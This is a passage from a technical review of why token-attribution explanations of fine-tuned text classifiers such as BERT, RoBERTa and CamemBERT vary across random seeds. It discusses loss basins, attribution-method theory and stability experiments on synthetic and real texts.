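RoBERTa is a more important exception. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, the barriers were about as high as for BERT, but the classifiers did not form clear clusters, and they did much better than BERT's on the lexical-overlap cases. Different seeds can therefore produce models separated by barriers but not two distinct strategies. Much of the evidence on unstable explanations comes from RoBERTa and CamemBERT, which has the same design, so the two-basin account may not apply to that evidence.

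Even for BERT, the clusters depend on the training procedure. Juneja and colleagues trained the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole classifier. The convexity gaps became much smaller and the clusters largely disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. Scores on the lexical-overlap cases changed only slightly.

The word "basin" refers only to straight paths, so it can also make the two MNLI clusters seem more isolated than they are. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the clusters along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. Performance on the lexical-overlap cases got worse along these paths, so many other solutions with similar loss but different behaviour lie between the ones that training found.

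A barrier may still be a useful sign that two models work differently. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, propose that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for rearranged neurons. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. To test the proposal, they added small boxes to images so that each box's position indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while others trained without boxes ignored it. A curved low-loss path could connect the two kinds of network, but a straight one could not. This supports the proposal, but the networks differed in their training data, which is a much larger change than a new seed.

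The reverse does not hold, because models with different mechanisms can be connected by a straight path without a barrier, as Lubana and colleagues point out. In the earlier example of a news classifier with two weights, the two runs ended at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Any mixture of these also has weights that add up to 1, so there is no barrier between the runs and they are in the same basin, even though they depend mostly on different words.

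### Differences on ordinary texts

Diagnostic sets contain unusual sentences, but a developer may care more about ordinary ones. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured how often runs disagree on ordinary sentences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests, and compared the predictions of all ten pairs of runs. The table shows three tasks on which all the runs succeeded. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

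| Task | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Same label from two runs (%) | Examples with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (GLUE version) | 84.0 | 0.5 | 92.8 | about 20 |
| BoolQ | 85.1 | 0.2 | 94.8 | about 100 |
| QQP | 92.0 | 0.07 | 96.0 | about 1,600 |

QQP has the most stable accuracy, but two runs still gave different labels to about 1,600 of some 40,000 question pairs. Accuracy stayed the same because each run was right on about half of those pairs. On some other tasks, agreement was much lower, but so was the accuracy of some runs. For example, on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, two runs agreed on only 72% of examples and the standard deviation of accuracy was 18 points, probably because some runs failed.

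Disagreement over individual labels is weaker evidence than the HANS results that classifiers use different strategies. Two classifiers could weigh the same words in almost the same way and still disagree on borderline texts. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, exactly half of the 100 classifiers were right on each of eight ordinary pairs, which the researchers thought were probably close to a boundary that most of the classifiers shared.

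Models can give matching outputs without having matching internal representations. Yang and Park took two of their small Transformers that generalised badly after fine-tuning and tried to improve them using a better model. Training them to copy its predictions increased how often their top prediction matched its own from 81% to about 84%, but their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities stayed around 7%. Training them to copy its internal vectors raised that accuracy to 28% and 27%. The models had different pretraining seeds, so their representations may differ more than those of two models fine-tuned from the same encoder.

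Fairness tests give another view of differences that accuracy hides. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen pretrained models to recognise toxic posts. For each classifier, they compared posts that mention religion with posts that do not, and calculated two gaps:

- the difference in the share of toxic posts that the classifier catches;
- the difference in the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags.

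The larger of these is their measure of unfairness, equalized odds. On HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and a similar site, different seeds for DeBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, produced gaps from 0.11 to 0.30. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless posts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Depending on the seed, the classifier could therefore treat otherwise comparable categories of post differently by 11 or 30 percentage points when one category mentions religion and the other doesn't.

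On Jigsaw, a much larger set of comments on news articles, the gap varied by no more than about 0.05. The variation on HateXplain may be partly noise, because each gap depends on a fraction of the test posts, so a few changed labels affect it more than overall accuracy. A large gap also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on religious words, since posts that mention religion may differ from other posts in tone or topic. Baldini and colleagues note that their results agree with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how strongly their outputs depended on gender.

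### Could basins explain unstable attributions?

Given the results on HANS, some differences between attributions probably reflect real differences in the models' strategies. One classifier may label an ordinary pair "entailment" because the words match, and another because the sentence structure supports it. An accurate attribution method should give these classifiers different scores on at least some texts, even when both predict the correct label.

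No published study appears to have compared token attributions within and between basins, so it is unclear whether basins cause unstable attributions. Brown and colleagues came closest, but they compared internal representations. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) connected research on loss landscapes with research on near-equivalent models, which they observed had developed "almost in parallel". They trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, and combined models from nearby points or from curved low-loss paths to get more consistent explanations. They used tables rather than text, and did not test whether models in the same basin have more similar explanations than models in different basins.

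The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make, because McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 classifiers. A researcher could compute attributions for the 6,526 pairs that every classifier labelled correctly, and check whether they correlate more strongly between classifiers in the same cluster than between classifiers in different clusters.

The cluster sizes limit how much of the disagreement between attributions the clusters could explain. One hundred classifiers form 4,950 pairs. With clusters of 88 and 12, only 88 × 12 = 1,056 pairs, or 21%, consist of classifiers from different clusters. Even if attributions were identical within each cluster and uncorrelated between clusters, the average correlation over all pairs would be 0.79. With two clusters of 50 it would be 0.49, and it would take six or seven clusters of equal size to bring it down to about 0.15.

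The correlations for the 200 CamemBERT runs were about 0.15 for one text and 0.4 for the other. Two basins could produce such low values only if attributions also varied considerably within each basin or were opposed between basins. Strongly opposed groups should be visible in a plot of the explanations, but Bogaert's small analysis of 100 explanations found no clear clusters. For these classifiers, much of the variation probably comes from differences between runs that use broadly similar strategies.

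## How does a difference between models become a difference in token scores?

Two classifiers can give almost the same output for every ordinary text and still have very different token scores. An example with only two words shows how this happens.

### Two words that always occur together

Suppose that "brilliant" and "moving" both occur in every positive review and in no negative one. Let a be 1 if a review contains "brilliant" and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for "moving". Three training runs produce models with the following logits, where a value above zero means "positive":

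- Model A: 4a − 2
- Model B: 4b − 2
- Model C: 2a + 2b − 2

All three models give a logit of 2 to a review with both words and −2 to a review with neither, so their outputs match on every training and test review. As in the earlier example with the phrase and the news agency, the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

The attributions for a review with both words differ between the models. The table gives the integrated gradients for a baseline of (0, 0). The Shapley values equal the integrated gradients because the models are linear.

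| | Score for "brilliant" | Score for "moving" | Sum | Logit for "brilliant" alone | Logit for "moving" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the text, which here is 2 − (−2) = 4. Sundararajan and colleagues call this rule completeness. Scores of (3, 1) or (7, −3) would also satisfy it. Checking completeness can reveal an arithmetic mistake, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 4 between the words.

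The last two columns show why the attributions differ. For a review that contains only "brilliant", the probability of "positive" is 88% in model A, 12% in model B and 50% in model C. Each attribution is correct for its own model. It describes what that model would predict if one word were present without the other, and the data contain no such review.

Words rarely appear together so consistently in real texts, but a film review may praise the film in several places. Zafar and colleagues name this redundancy as a possible cause of the disagreement they measured. If some reviews contained only one of the two words, training would start to make the three models more alike, although two or three passes over the data might not remove the difference.

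### What different scores prove

An attribution method is useful for comparing models only if a difference in scores implies some difference between the models. Sundararajan and colleagues' condition of implementation invariance makes this precise. For any two networks F and G, an attribution method A must satisfy:

if F(x) = G(x) for all x, then A_F(x, x′) = A_G(x, x′) for every input x and baseline x′

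Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on how the output changes with the input. By the chain rule, the product of the intermediate steps' derivatives is the same whatever those steps are. Integrated gradients also meet it because they add up gradients, and exact Shapley values meet it because they use only the outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as implementation invariant. In practice, this holds only if both models get the same random draws or there are enough draws for the noise to vanish.

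So if two models get different exact Shapley values for the same text and baseline, their outputs must differ on at least one version of the text with some words removed. If their integrated gradients differ, their outputs must differ somewhere close to the straight path from the baseline to the text. In both cases, the outputs can still match on the text itself and on the baseline, as they do for models A and B.

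For text, gradient methods treat the token vectors as the input, but full fine-tuning changes those vectors too. Suppose each token vector is a single number e. One run represents "brilliant" as 1 and computes the logit 4e − 2, while another represents it as 2 and computes 2e − 2. Both logits are 2, but the gradient is 4 in the first run and 2 in the second. Two classifiers could therefore give equal outputs for every possible text and still have different gradients, so the guarantee requires the same input representation as well as the same baseline. Zafar and colleagues trained at most the last two encoder layers and left the token vectors unchanged, so their pairs meet this condition.

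LRP has no such guarantee, as Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two small networks in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU of F and G are equal. If x₁ is below 1, both expressions are zero or negative, so both networks output 0. F and G are therefore functionally equivalent. For the input (3, 1), both output 1.

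Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as a method that replaces gradients with larger, discrete steps. Take such a step from (0, 0) to (3, 1):

- In F, the expression inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but the output rises only from 0 to 1, so each contribution counts for half. x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −1, which gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.
- In G, the inner expression rises from 0 to 1 and so does the output, so each contribution counts in full. x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1, which gives scores of 2 and −1.

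Both pairs of scores add up to 1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

This calculation does not apply directly to the UCLouvain group's version of LRP. That version uses attention weights, which can differ between two networks with equal outputs. Some of the disagreement between CamemBERT runs could therefore reflect internal differences that don't affect any output. The group's experiments do not separate this disagreement from disagreement caused by differences in the models' outputs.

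### Similar outputs, different gradients

Equal functions have equal gradients, but nearly equal functions may not. Take model C and add a small, rapid ripple:

Model R: 2a + 2b − 2 + 0.01 sin(200(a − b))

A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so R's output is never more than 0.01 away from C's. But the ripple's slope can be much larger than its height. Its derivative with respect to a is 0.01 × 200 × cos(200(a − b)), which is 2 when a equals b, and its derivative with respect to b is then −2. For a review with both words, R's gradient is therefore (4, 0), while C's is (2, 2).

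Integrated gradients have the same problem. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a equals b at every point, so R's integrated gradients are also (4, 0). This is the same attribution as model A's, although R's outputs are almost the same as C's. In general, a ripple of height h and frequency k changes the output by at most h and the gradient by up to hk. Because k can be arbitrarily large, no limit on the difference in outputs guarantees similar gradients.

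Shapley values are safer in this respect. For R they are 1.99 and 2.01, almost the same as C's. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs. If two models' outputs differ by at most δ on every masked version of a text, each of these differences changes by at most 2δ from one model to the other, and so does the average. A large gap between two models' exact Shapley values therefore means that their outputs differ substantially on some masked version of the text.

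Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a more extreme result for models that only have to agree on labels. They take any two-class classifier and an unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. They then construct a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradients of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the decision boundary. To do this, they add a constant to g where the first classifier predicts one label and subtract a constant where it predicts the other. This sets the sign of the output, and therefore the label, without changing the gradient. The logits of the two classifiers can be very different, so the theorem does not cover models with equal outputs.

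Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that something similar can be done deliberately. For any classifier, they can construct another that behaves the same on the data, with the same training, validation and test errors, but has whatever explanation maps they choose.

These results prove that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Black and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on tables of data. On German Credit, a small dataset about credit risk, models with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Rough functions like R could cause this, but so could smooth functions that use different features, like A and B.

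The evidence of roughness is better for image models. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added random noise to 1,735 photographs and compared each gradient map with the map for the original photograph. They tested two ordinary networks and two robust ones, which were trained to ignore small changes in pixels. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times higher for the robust networks. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, which means noise changed their gradients almost completely. The robust networks were also less accurate, at 51% and 56% compared with 69% and 76% for the ordinary ones.

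SmoothGrad can separate the two causes because averaging gradients over noisy inputs removes a ripple but leaves a real difference in weights. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a and b reduces the ripple's average slope from 2 to about 0.04, so R's averaged gradient becomes (2.04, 1.96). Model A's gradient is the same everywhere, so it stays at (4, 0). If ripples caused most of the disagreement between fine-tuned encoders, smoothing should bring their attributions closer together. In Zafar and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad had a higher average overlap than plain saliency for RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa but a lower one for BERT and DistilBERT. This is little evidence that ripples are the main cause, although the noise may have been too small to remove them.

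### Inputs that training did not cover

To score "moving", a method based on removing words has to run the classifier on a review without that word. With two words, exact Shapley values use four versions of the review: one with both words, one with neither, and one with each word alone. Training determined the output for only the first two. Models A and B get different Shapley values entirely because their outputs differ on the single-word versions.

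Longer texts have far more of these artificial versions. A text of 50 tokens has 2⁵⁰ versions, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and normally a person wrote only the complete one. The method also requires a replacement for each removed token. When Zafar and colleagues measured infidelity, they used the token for an unknown word, so a half-masked headline could contain as many unknown words as real ones.

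This token is especially unusual for RoBERTa, whose tokenizer can break any string into known pieces and so hardly ever uses it, which leaves the token's vector almost untrained. Zafar and colleagues also used the token as the baseline for integrated gradients, which might help explain why RoBERTa had the lowest overlap with that method. But RoBERTa also had the lowest overlap with gradient saliency, which needs no baseline, so the choice of baseline can't be the only reason.

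Integrated gradients use artificial inputs too. With a baseline of zero vectors, every token vector halfway along the path from baseline to input has half its normal length, and no text matches that sequence of vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline is not a valid text, but defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit as words become less important. They also warn that Shapley values rely on combinations of input and baseline that may be very different from anything in the training data, and suspect that this could distort the scores. The same concern applies to the path that integrated gradients follow.

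Two models can give a text the same output but different token scores because they give the baseline different outputs. Suppose two runs both give a review a logit of 2, but one gives the baseline 0 and the other gives it −2. The token scores then have to add up to 2 in the first run and 4 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but a baseline that meets this condition in one run may not in another. Zafar and colleagues mention earlier research in which neural models stayed highly confident after losing most of their input, so an almost empty text does not always produce a neutral output.

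*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) explains that on these artificial inputs, which are unlike the training data, a model's output depends partly on the seed and on the assumptions built into the model, so the explanation does too. Training pushes all runs towards the same labels on real texts but not on half-masked ones, which have no labels. The paper also notes that the seed affects outputs on ordinary data, so more natural inputs would not remove the effect entirely.

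One possible remedy is to replace a removed word with a plausible one. *Double Trouble* (2021) examined a method that uses BERT to suggest replacements, and found that BERT predicted the original word about 49% of the time on film-review sentences, 60% on sentence pairs for natural language inference and 65% on a reading-comprehension dataset. When this happens, the text is unchanged, so a highly predictable word gets a low score however important it is to the classifier.

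This method works worst on words that always occur together. If BERT always restores either "brilliant" or "moving" when the other is present, removing one word at a time gives both words a score of zero under models A, B and C. The three explanations then agree perfectly but do not show what any of the models uses.

The choice of replacement therefore partly determines what an attribution measures. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* makes this point for tabular data, where KernelSHAP fills in missing values from a set of background examples. Different backgrounds define different target Shapley values, so even unlimited computing power would not remove the difference. Summarising the background with a few typical examples made the scores much steadier from one repeat to the next, but steadier scores can still estimate a different target from the one the full background defines. On a large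 credit dataset, 78% to 90% of comparisons with full-background explanations showed more disagreement over the top three features than the paper's benchmark for randomly perturbed rankings.

### One number per word

A Transformer computes each word's vector from the whole text, but a shaded map has room for only one number per word. Bogaert and Standaert describe explanation formats with three numbers, (t, d, o):

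- t is the number of words that get a score together;
- d is the number of values for each word or group of words;
- o is the statistic that summarises the scores from different runs, with 1 for the mean and 2 for the variance.

The usual format is (1, 1, 1), which means word-level, univariate and first-order. Bogaert and Standaert start from the assumption that readers can understand only this format. In a thesis, Bogaert calls the assumption intuitive but says that no human experiment or earlier literature supports it.

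Explanations that give more than one score per word quickly become unwieldy. One alternative in the thesis shows the attention between every two words in each attention head, one of the parallel components that a layer uses to exchange information between words. CamemBERT's base model has 12 heads per layer, so a 50-word text would need 50 × 50 × 12 = 30,000 numbers for a single layer instead of 50.

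The first loss of information comes from scoring a token by the length of its gradient, which discards the direction. Two runs can then give a word the same score even when the same change to that word has opposite effects in each. Multiplying the gradient by the input and summing the components preserves a sign, but in most of Zafar and colleagues' tests, this was much worse than using the length at identifying the tokens that a prediction depended on.

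Effects of word combinations also disappear from token scores. Let n and g be 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a model's logit is 2g − 4ng. The logit is 2 for "good" alone and −2 for "not good". For "not good", integrated gradients and Shapley values both give −2 to "not" and 0 to "good", because the positive effect of "good" on its own and its negative effect in combination with "not" cancel out. A reader would conclude that "good" had no influence, although removing it would raise the logit from −2 to 0.

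Because of this, identical scores can also conceal different models. Compare model C with two new ones:

| | Logit | Logit for one word alone | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Gradient for a review with both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2a + 2b − 2 | 0 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Model D | 4ab − 2 | −2 | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Model E | 4(a + b − ab) − 2 | 2 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

Model D needs both words to predict "positive", while model E needs only one. They give opposite labels to every review with just one of the words, but their integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same for a review with both. Different scores prove that two models differ, but models with equal scores can differ too.

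Some evidence does not belong to any word in the text. Loncour and colleagues trained RoBERTa on artificial sentences in which one class always contained the name "John" and the other had a random word in its place. The absence of "John" identifies the second class, but LRP can only score words that are present. On average, the highest scores in that class seemed to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Simple models also have this problem, including the logistic regression with 18 linguistic features that Bogaert and Standaert compared with CamemBERT. Two of the features, vocabulary variety and average word length, describe the whole article, so the word map leaves them out.

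The third loss comes from averaging over runs. The mean of model A's scores, (4, 0), and model B's, (0, 4), is (2, 2), which matches neither model's scores. Bogaert and Standaert suggest that some of the variance they count as noise might be informative, for example if different runs corresponded to human readers' different views of the same article.

Bogaert and colleagues at UCLouvain proposed that a mismatch between complex models and simple explanations makes the explanations more sensitive to randomness. Bogaert and Standaert similarly suggest in *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations* that fine-tuned models probably use features that are hard to reduce to single words. This is still a hypothesis, because the group has measured stability only for single-word scores.

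The two-word models show that changing the format of an explanation can either hide or reveal disagreement. Scoring "brilliant" and "moving" as a pair gives 4 for models A, B and C, so their disagreement disappears. Zafar and colleagues' finding that two BERT models agreed more on sentence scores than on token scores fits this pattern. But the pair's score no longer shows that models A and B would give different labels to a review containing only one of the words. Models C, D and E already agree on the scores for single words, but a format that also showed the effect of the combination would reveal a disagreement.

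### Noise from the attribution method

KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad add sampling noise of their own to the variation that comes from training. Let a be the score of one token, which depends on the run s and on the method's random draws. Its total variance splits into two parts:

Var(a) = Var over runs (E[a | s]) + E over runs (Var(a | s))

The first part is the variance between runs, after averaging out the method's noise. The second is the average variance within a single model when the method is repeated.

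For example, suppose a token's score is equally likely to be 3 or 5 in one run, and 1 or 3 in another. The four values have a variance of 2. The run averages are 4 and 2, so the variance between runs is 1, and the variance within each run is also 1. Half of the total variation therefore comes from the method, and a study with only one explanation per model could not detect this.

With a limited number of repeats, each model's average still contains some noise. A researcher who repeats the method k times on each model should correct for this by subtracting the within-model variance divided by k from the variance of the averages. Using more samples inside the method also reduces the noise. For example, raising SmoothGrad's sample size from 50 to 800 cuts the standard deviation of its noise to a quarter.

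A similar correction works for correlations. Suppose two explanations of the same model, made with independent draws, correlate at 0.8, and explanations of two different models correlate at 0.6. If the noise is independent and equally strong for both models, the two models' explanations would correlate at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 without the noise.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* made this kind of separation for tabular data. It changed the model's seed with the explanation settings fixed, then changed the seed that selects the background examples with the model fixed. On the two small datasets (392 and 988 rows), changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement. On the two large ones (about 45,000 rows each), changing the background seed caused more. On one large dataset, the most important feature differed in 32% of comparisons between repeated explanations of the same neural network,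 even with an improved way of choosing the background examples.

These results do not show how much of the variance in text explanations comes from the explanation method. When KernelSHAP uses a fixed replacement token, it does not sample background examples, so only its choice of subsets is random. The experiment also did not pair every model seed with every explanation seed, so it compares the two sources of variance but does not measure exactly how much each contributes.

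The within-model part is zero for LRP, gradient saliency and integrated gradients because they involve no random draws. Integrated gradients can still contain a small non-random error, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking it.

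Settings that stay the same in every run add no variance, but they can change how similar two models appear. When Bansal and colleagues increased SmoothGrad's sample size for image classifiers, its maps for an ordinary network became up to 1.4 times more similar to the plain gradient maps of a robust network, although the two networks are very different. A setting could likewise increase agreement between the explanations of fine-tuned text classifiers without the classifiers having more in common.

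Bansal and colleagues also found that changing a method's settings could change individual maps considerably. With LIME, which masks random parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, changing the random seed was enough to do this. The average accuracy of the explanations over the whole dataset did not reveal this sensitivity. The study covers only images, but a method applied to text may also score equally well on average in every run while highlighting different words in a particular review.

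## What makes explanations more or less stable?

Explanations agree more closely for some texts and tasks than for others, and they agree more when training changes less of the model. The causes are hard to separate on real texts, because collections on different topics usually also differ in length, vocabulary and difficulty. Loncour and colleagues therefore started with artificial sentences, in which they could change one thing at a time.

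For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 models with one pass through the training texts and kept 100 equivalent ones. They then measured how well the models' LRP explanations of compatible texts correlated with the mean explanation.

### One decisive word

In the simplest dataset, every sentence is ten words long and comes in two versions, one with the name "John" and one with "James", and the name is the only difference between the two classes. All the models reached 100% test accuracy, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the relevance on the name. This agreement is a useful check on LRP, because LRP can in principle give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

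Loncour and colleagues then shuffled the words in every sentence and trained new models. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but stability fell slightly, and the fall was statistically significant for all but one text. The correlations remained close to 1, so the effect is detectable mainly because 100 runs give very narrow confidence intervals. They suggest that the attention mechanism picks up weak relations between words even when the task doesn't need them, and that these relations show up in the LRP scores.

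In the master's thesis where some of these experiments began, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) found that the name had the highest score in every run for every unshuffled ten-word sentence. The small disagreement between runs therefore came only from the near-zero scores of the other words. In 50-word sentences, shuffling no longer made a clear difference.

Other changes that should be irrelevant also had small effects. Bogaert reports that adding a full stop to every sentence lowered stability because the last word then received more relevance. This may be because attention heads that aren't useful for a task tend to attend to punctuation. When Loncour replaced "James" with "Jane", stability fell in both classes, and it fell further for the "John" sentences, even though their wording hadn't changed. The thesis doesn't explain this, and one pair of names isn't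 enough to show whether gender played a role.

### Longer texts

Loncour compared the ten-word sentences with 50-word texts in which the name also determined the label. The correlations were lower for the longer texts, and the confidence intervals overlapped in only 12 of 100 randomly matched pairs.

Part of this effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose that the decisive word always scores 1, and that each of the other n − 1 words has a random score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. With many runs, the mean explanation is 1 for the decisive word and 0 for the rest, and a typical run's correlation with it is about

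1 / √(1 + (n − 1)s²)

If s is 0.03, the correlation is 0.996 for 10 words, 0.979 for 50 words and 0.86 for 400 words. It falls only because a longer text has more irrelevant words, whose noise lowers the correlation. Individual words are no noisier, and every run still identifies the same word as important.

Real articles are less simple, because longer ones usually contain more relevant words too. The available evidence still suggests that explanations are less stable for longer texts. Bogaert examined four short and four long texts from a task of separating news from opinion. Under full fine-tuning, correlations with the mean were around 0.7 for the short texts and 0.5 for the long ones. Wu and Ong also found less agreement on whole film reviews than on single sentences. Neither comparison isolates length, since Wu and Ong's reviews and sentences came from different datasets, and the opinion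 pieces in Bogaert's collection tend to be longer than the news.

### A class without a word of its own

In Loncour and colleagues' second experiment, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation with the mean fell to about 0.7 for this class but stayed close to 1 for the "John" class.

The correlation fell because LRP can't score a missing word. Loncour found one reason it didn't fall to zero, which is that the random replacement word often had the highest score in the average explanations. The models had apparently learned to detect the obvious mistake in sentences such as "be is going to the beach tomorrow". The replacement word therefore acted to some extent as a marker for the second class, so 0.7 probably overstates how stable explanations are without a marker.

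To remove this clue, Loncour deleted the name instead of replacing it, using 50-word texts so that the missing word would hardly affect their length. The correlations averaged about 0.6, and the lowest were around 0.45. These results are not strictly comparable with those of the first test, because the texts were five times as long. But even without the clue, the runs agreed far more than random scores would.

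A developer can't infer from a high test score that a model's explanations are stable. In these experiments, the models for "John" against "James" and for "John" against anything else all had essentially perfect accuracy, but their explanations differed greatly in stability.

### Scientific abstracts, news and film reviews

The third experiment compared two tasks on real texts. One was to classify abstracts from the preprint server arXiv as astrophysics of galaxies or number theory, with 5,000 abstracts of each. The other was to separate French news from opinion. Explanations were significantly more stable for the abstracts.

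Loncour and colleagues attribute the gap to vocabulary. Words such as "galaxy" or "prime" give an abstract's field away, while telling news from opinion requires more attention to how words relate to one another. The accuracies fit this account, at 99.8% for the abstracts and about 96% for the articles. But the two tasks differ in several other ways:

| | Abstracts | News and opinion |
|---|---|---|
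| Language | English | French |
| Encoder | RoBERTa | CamemBERT |
| Average length (tokens) | 148 | 339 |
| Accuracy (%) | 99.8 | about 96 |

The researchers acknowledge that length and language may have contributed. The encoder changes along with the language, and the articles are more than twice as long, a difference that could lower the correlation by itself. The experiment shows that stability can differ between tasks, but not which of these differences is responsible.

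Loncour's thesis contains a better-controlled comparison. It used CamemBERT to classify both the news and opinion articles, cut to at most 100 tokens, and short French film reviews that were either positive or negative. The film reviews were harder to classify, with an accuracy of 87.5% compared with 90.9% for the articles, but the explanations were similarly stable and many of the confidence intervals overlapped. This is evidence against difficulty as the main cause, although the 3.4-point gap is small and a larger one might have had an effect.

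The film reviews also complicate the argument about vocabulary, because they are full of strongly positive and negative words, yet their correlations with the mean were only around 0.5. Loncour suggests that a review with several such words, like "brilliant" and "moving", allows several reasonable explanations, and different runs may produce different ones. This can't fully explain the difference, because an abstract about galaxies also contains many words that indicate its field, and the abstracts had more stable explanations. As a next step, Loncour recommends varying the number of decisive words while keeping everything else the same, which no one has yet done.

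Within the French journalism task, explanations for news are consistently more stable than those for opinion. The difference remained when Loncour shortened all the articles, so length doesn't seem to be the reason. Loncour had expected explanations for opinion pieces to be more stable because these pieces contain more expressive language. Loncour suggests, though neither idea has been tested, that news follows a more standard structure and that opinion pieces vary so much that 10,000 articles may be too few to learn from.

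Loncour and colleagues conclude that the task affects stability most, the class less and word order least. That ranking depends on the examples they chose. If they had compared news and opinion with film reviews instead of abstracts, the effect of the task would have looked small.

### Tuning less of the model

If randomness in training causes the disagreement, letting training change less of the model might reduce it. Bogaert and Standaert tested this by reducing the fine-tuning surface, which they define as the number of bits that fine-tuning modifies. In one test, they froze CamemBERT's encoder and trained only the head. In another, they quantised the weights, storing each one less precisely, with 4 bits instead of 32. They tried two 4-bit formats, and also combined quantising with freezing.

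| | Tuned bits (millions) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 3,500 | 96.0 |
| Fully fine-tuned, then quantised | 74 | 96.7 and 96.1 |
| Frozen encoder | 18 | 96.0 |
| Frozen encoder, then quantised | 2.4 | 95.2 and 95.1 |

Freezing the encoder significantly reduced the noise (the average variance of a word's score across runs) without loss of accuracy. Quantising did not reduce the noise. Bogaert and Standaert concluded that the number of tuned bits does not predict stability.

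The figure of 74 million bits looks wrong, because 110 million weights with 4 bits each would need 440 million, and this weakens one part of the argument. Quantising the fully tuned model may have cut the number of tuned bits only about eightfold, while freezing cut it almost 200-fold, so the difference in stability could simply reflect the larger reduction. The quantised frozen models are a better test because they have the fewest tuned bits. If the number of bits is what matters, their explanations should be the most stable, but quantising tended to increase the spread of their scores. Bogaert's thesis later extended the comparison to eight texts. One of the two 4-bit formats made the frozen models' explanations less stable on all four short texts, and the results for the long texts were mixed.

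Bogaert and Standaert rounded the weights only after training had changed all of them at full precision, which is a more basic reason not to expect much from quantising. Each quantised model is an approximate copy of a model that already differed from the others, so it will normally keep those differences. Their experiment does not show what would happen if training could adjust only a few bits.

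Freezing the encoder has a much clearer effect. In Bogaert and colleagues' eight texts, the frozen models had more stable explanations than the fully fine-tuned ones, however many top words the explanations kept. For one text of 51 words, they reduced each explanation to its seven highest-scoring words and counted how many different words appeared across 100 runs. The count would be seven if every run selected the same words. It was 10 with a frozen encoder, whereas the fully fine-tuned models together used most of the words in the text.

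Some of the stability gained by freezing may come from differences other than the number of trainable weights. In the 2024 experiment, the frozen models' heads went through the training data 20 times, compared with twice for full fine-tuning, so they had more time to converge on similar solutions. The researchers also computed the text vectors once, before training the head, so dropout could add randomness only in the head.

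Freezing the encoder also changed which words the explanations emphasized. In one short news text, the frozen models gave more relevance to *policiers* (police officers) and *chargé* (charged), while the fully fine-tuned models gave more to the closing phrase *selon les journalistes* (according to the journalists). Both kinds of model were right 96% of the time. Freezing the encoder produces a different classifier, which may rely on different evidence.

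Some of the agreement between frozen models may also come from their shared encoder rather than from what they learned. LRP passes relevance back through the same twelve encoder layers in every run, so certain words could score highly whatever the head has learned. Zafar and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with gradient saliency. Comparing the frozen models with one that has a random head would show how much of their stability comes from the encoder, but the UCLouvain studies don't include this test.

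### The encoder is a random outcome too

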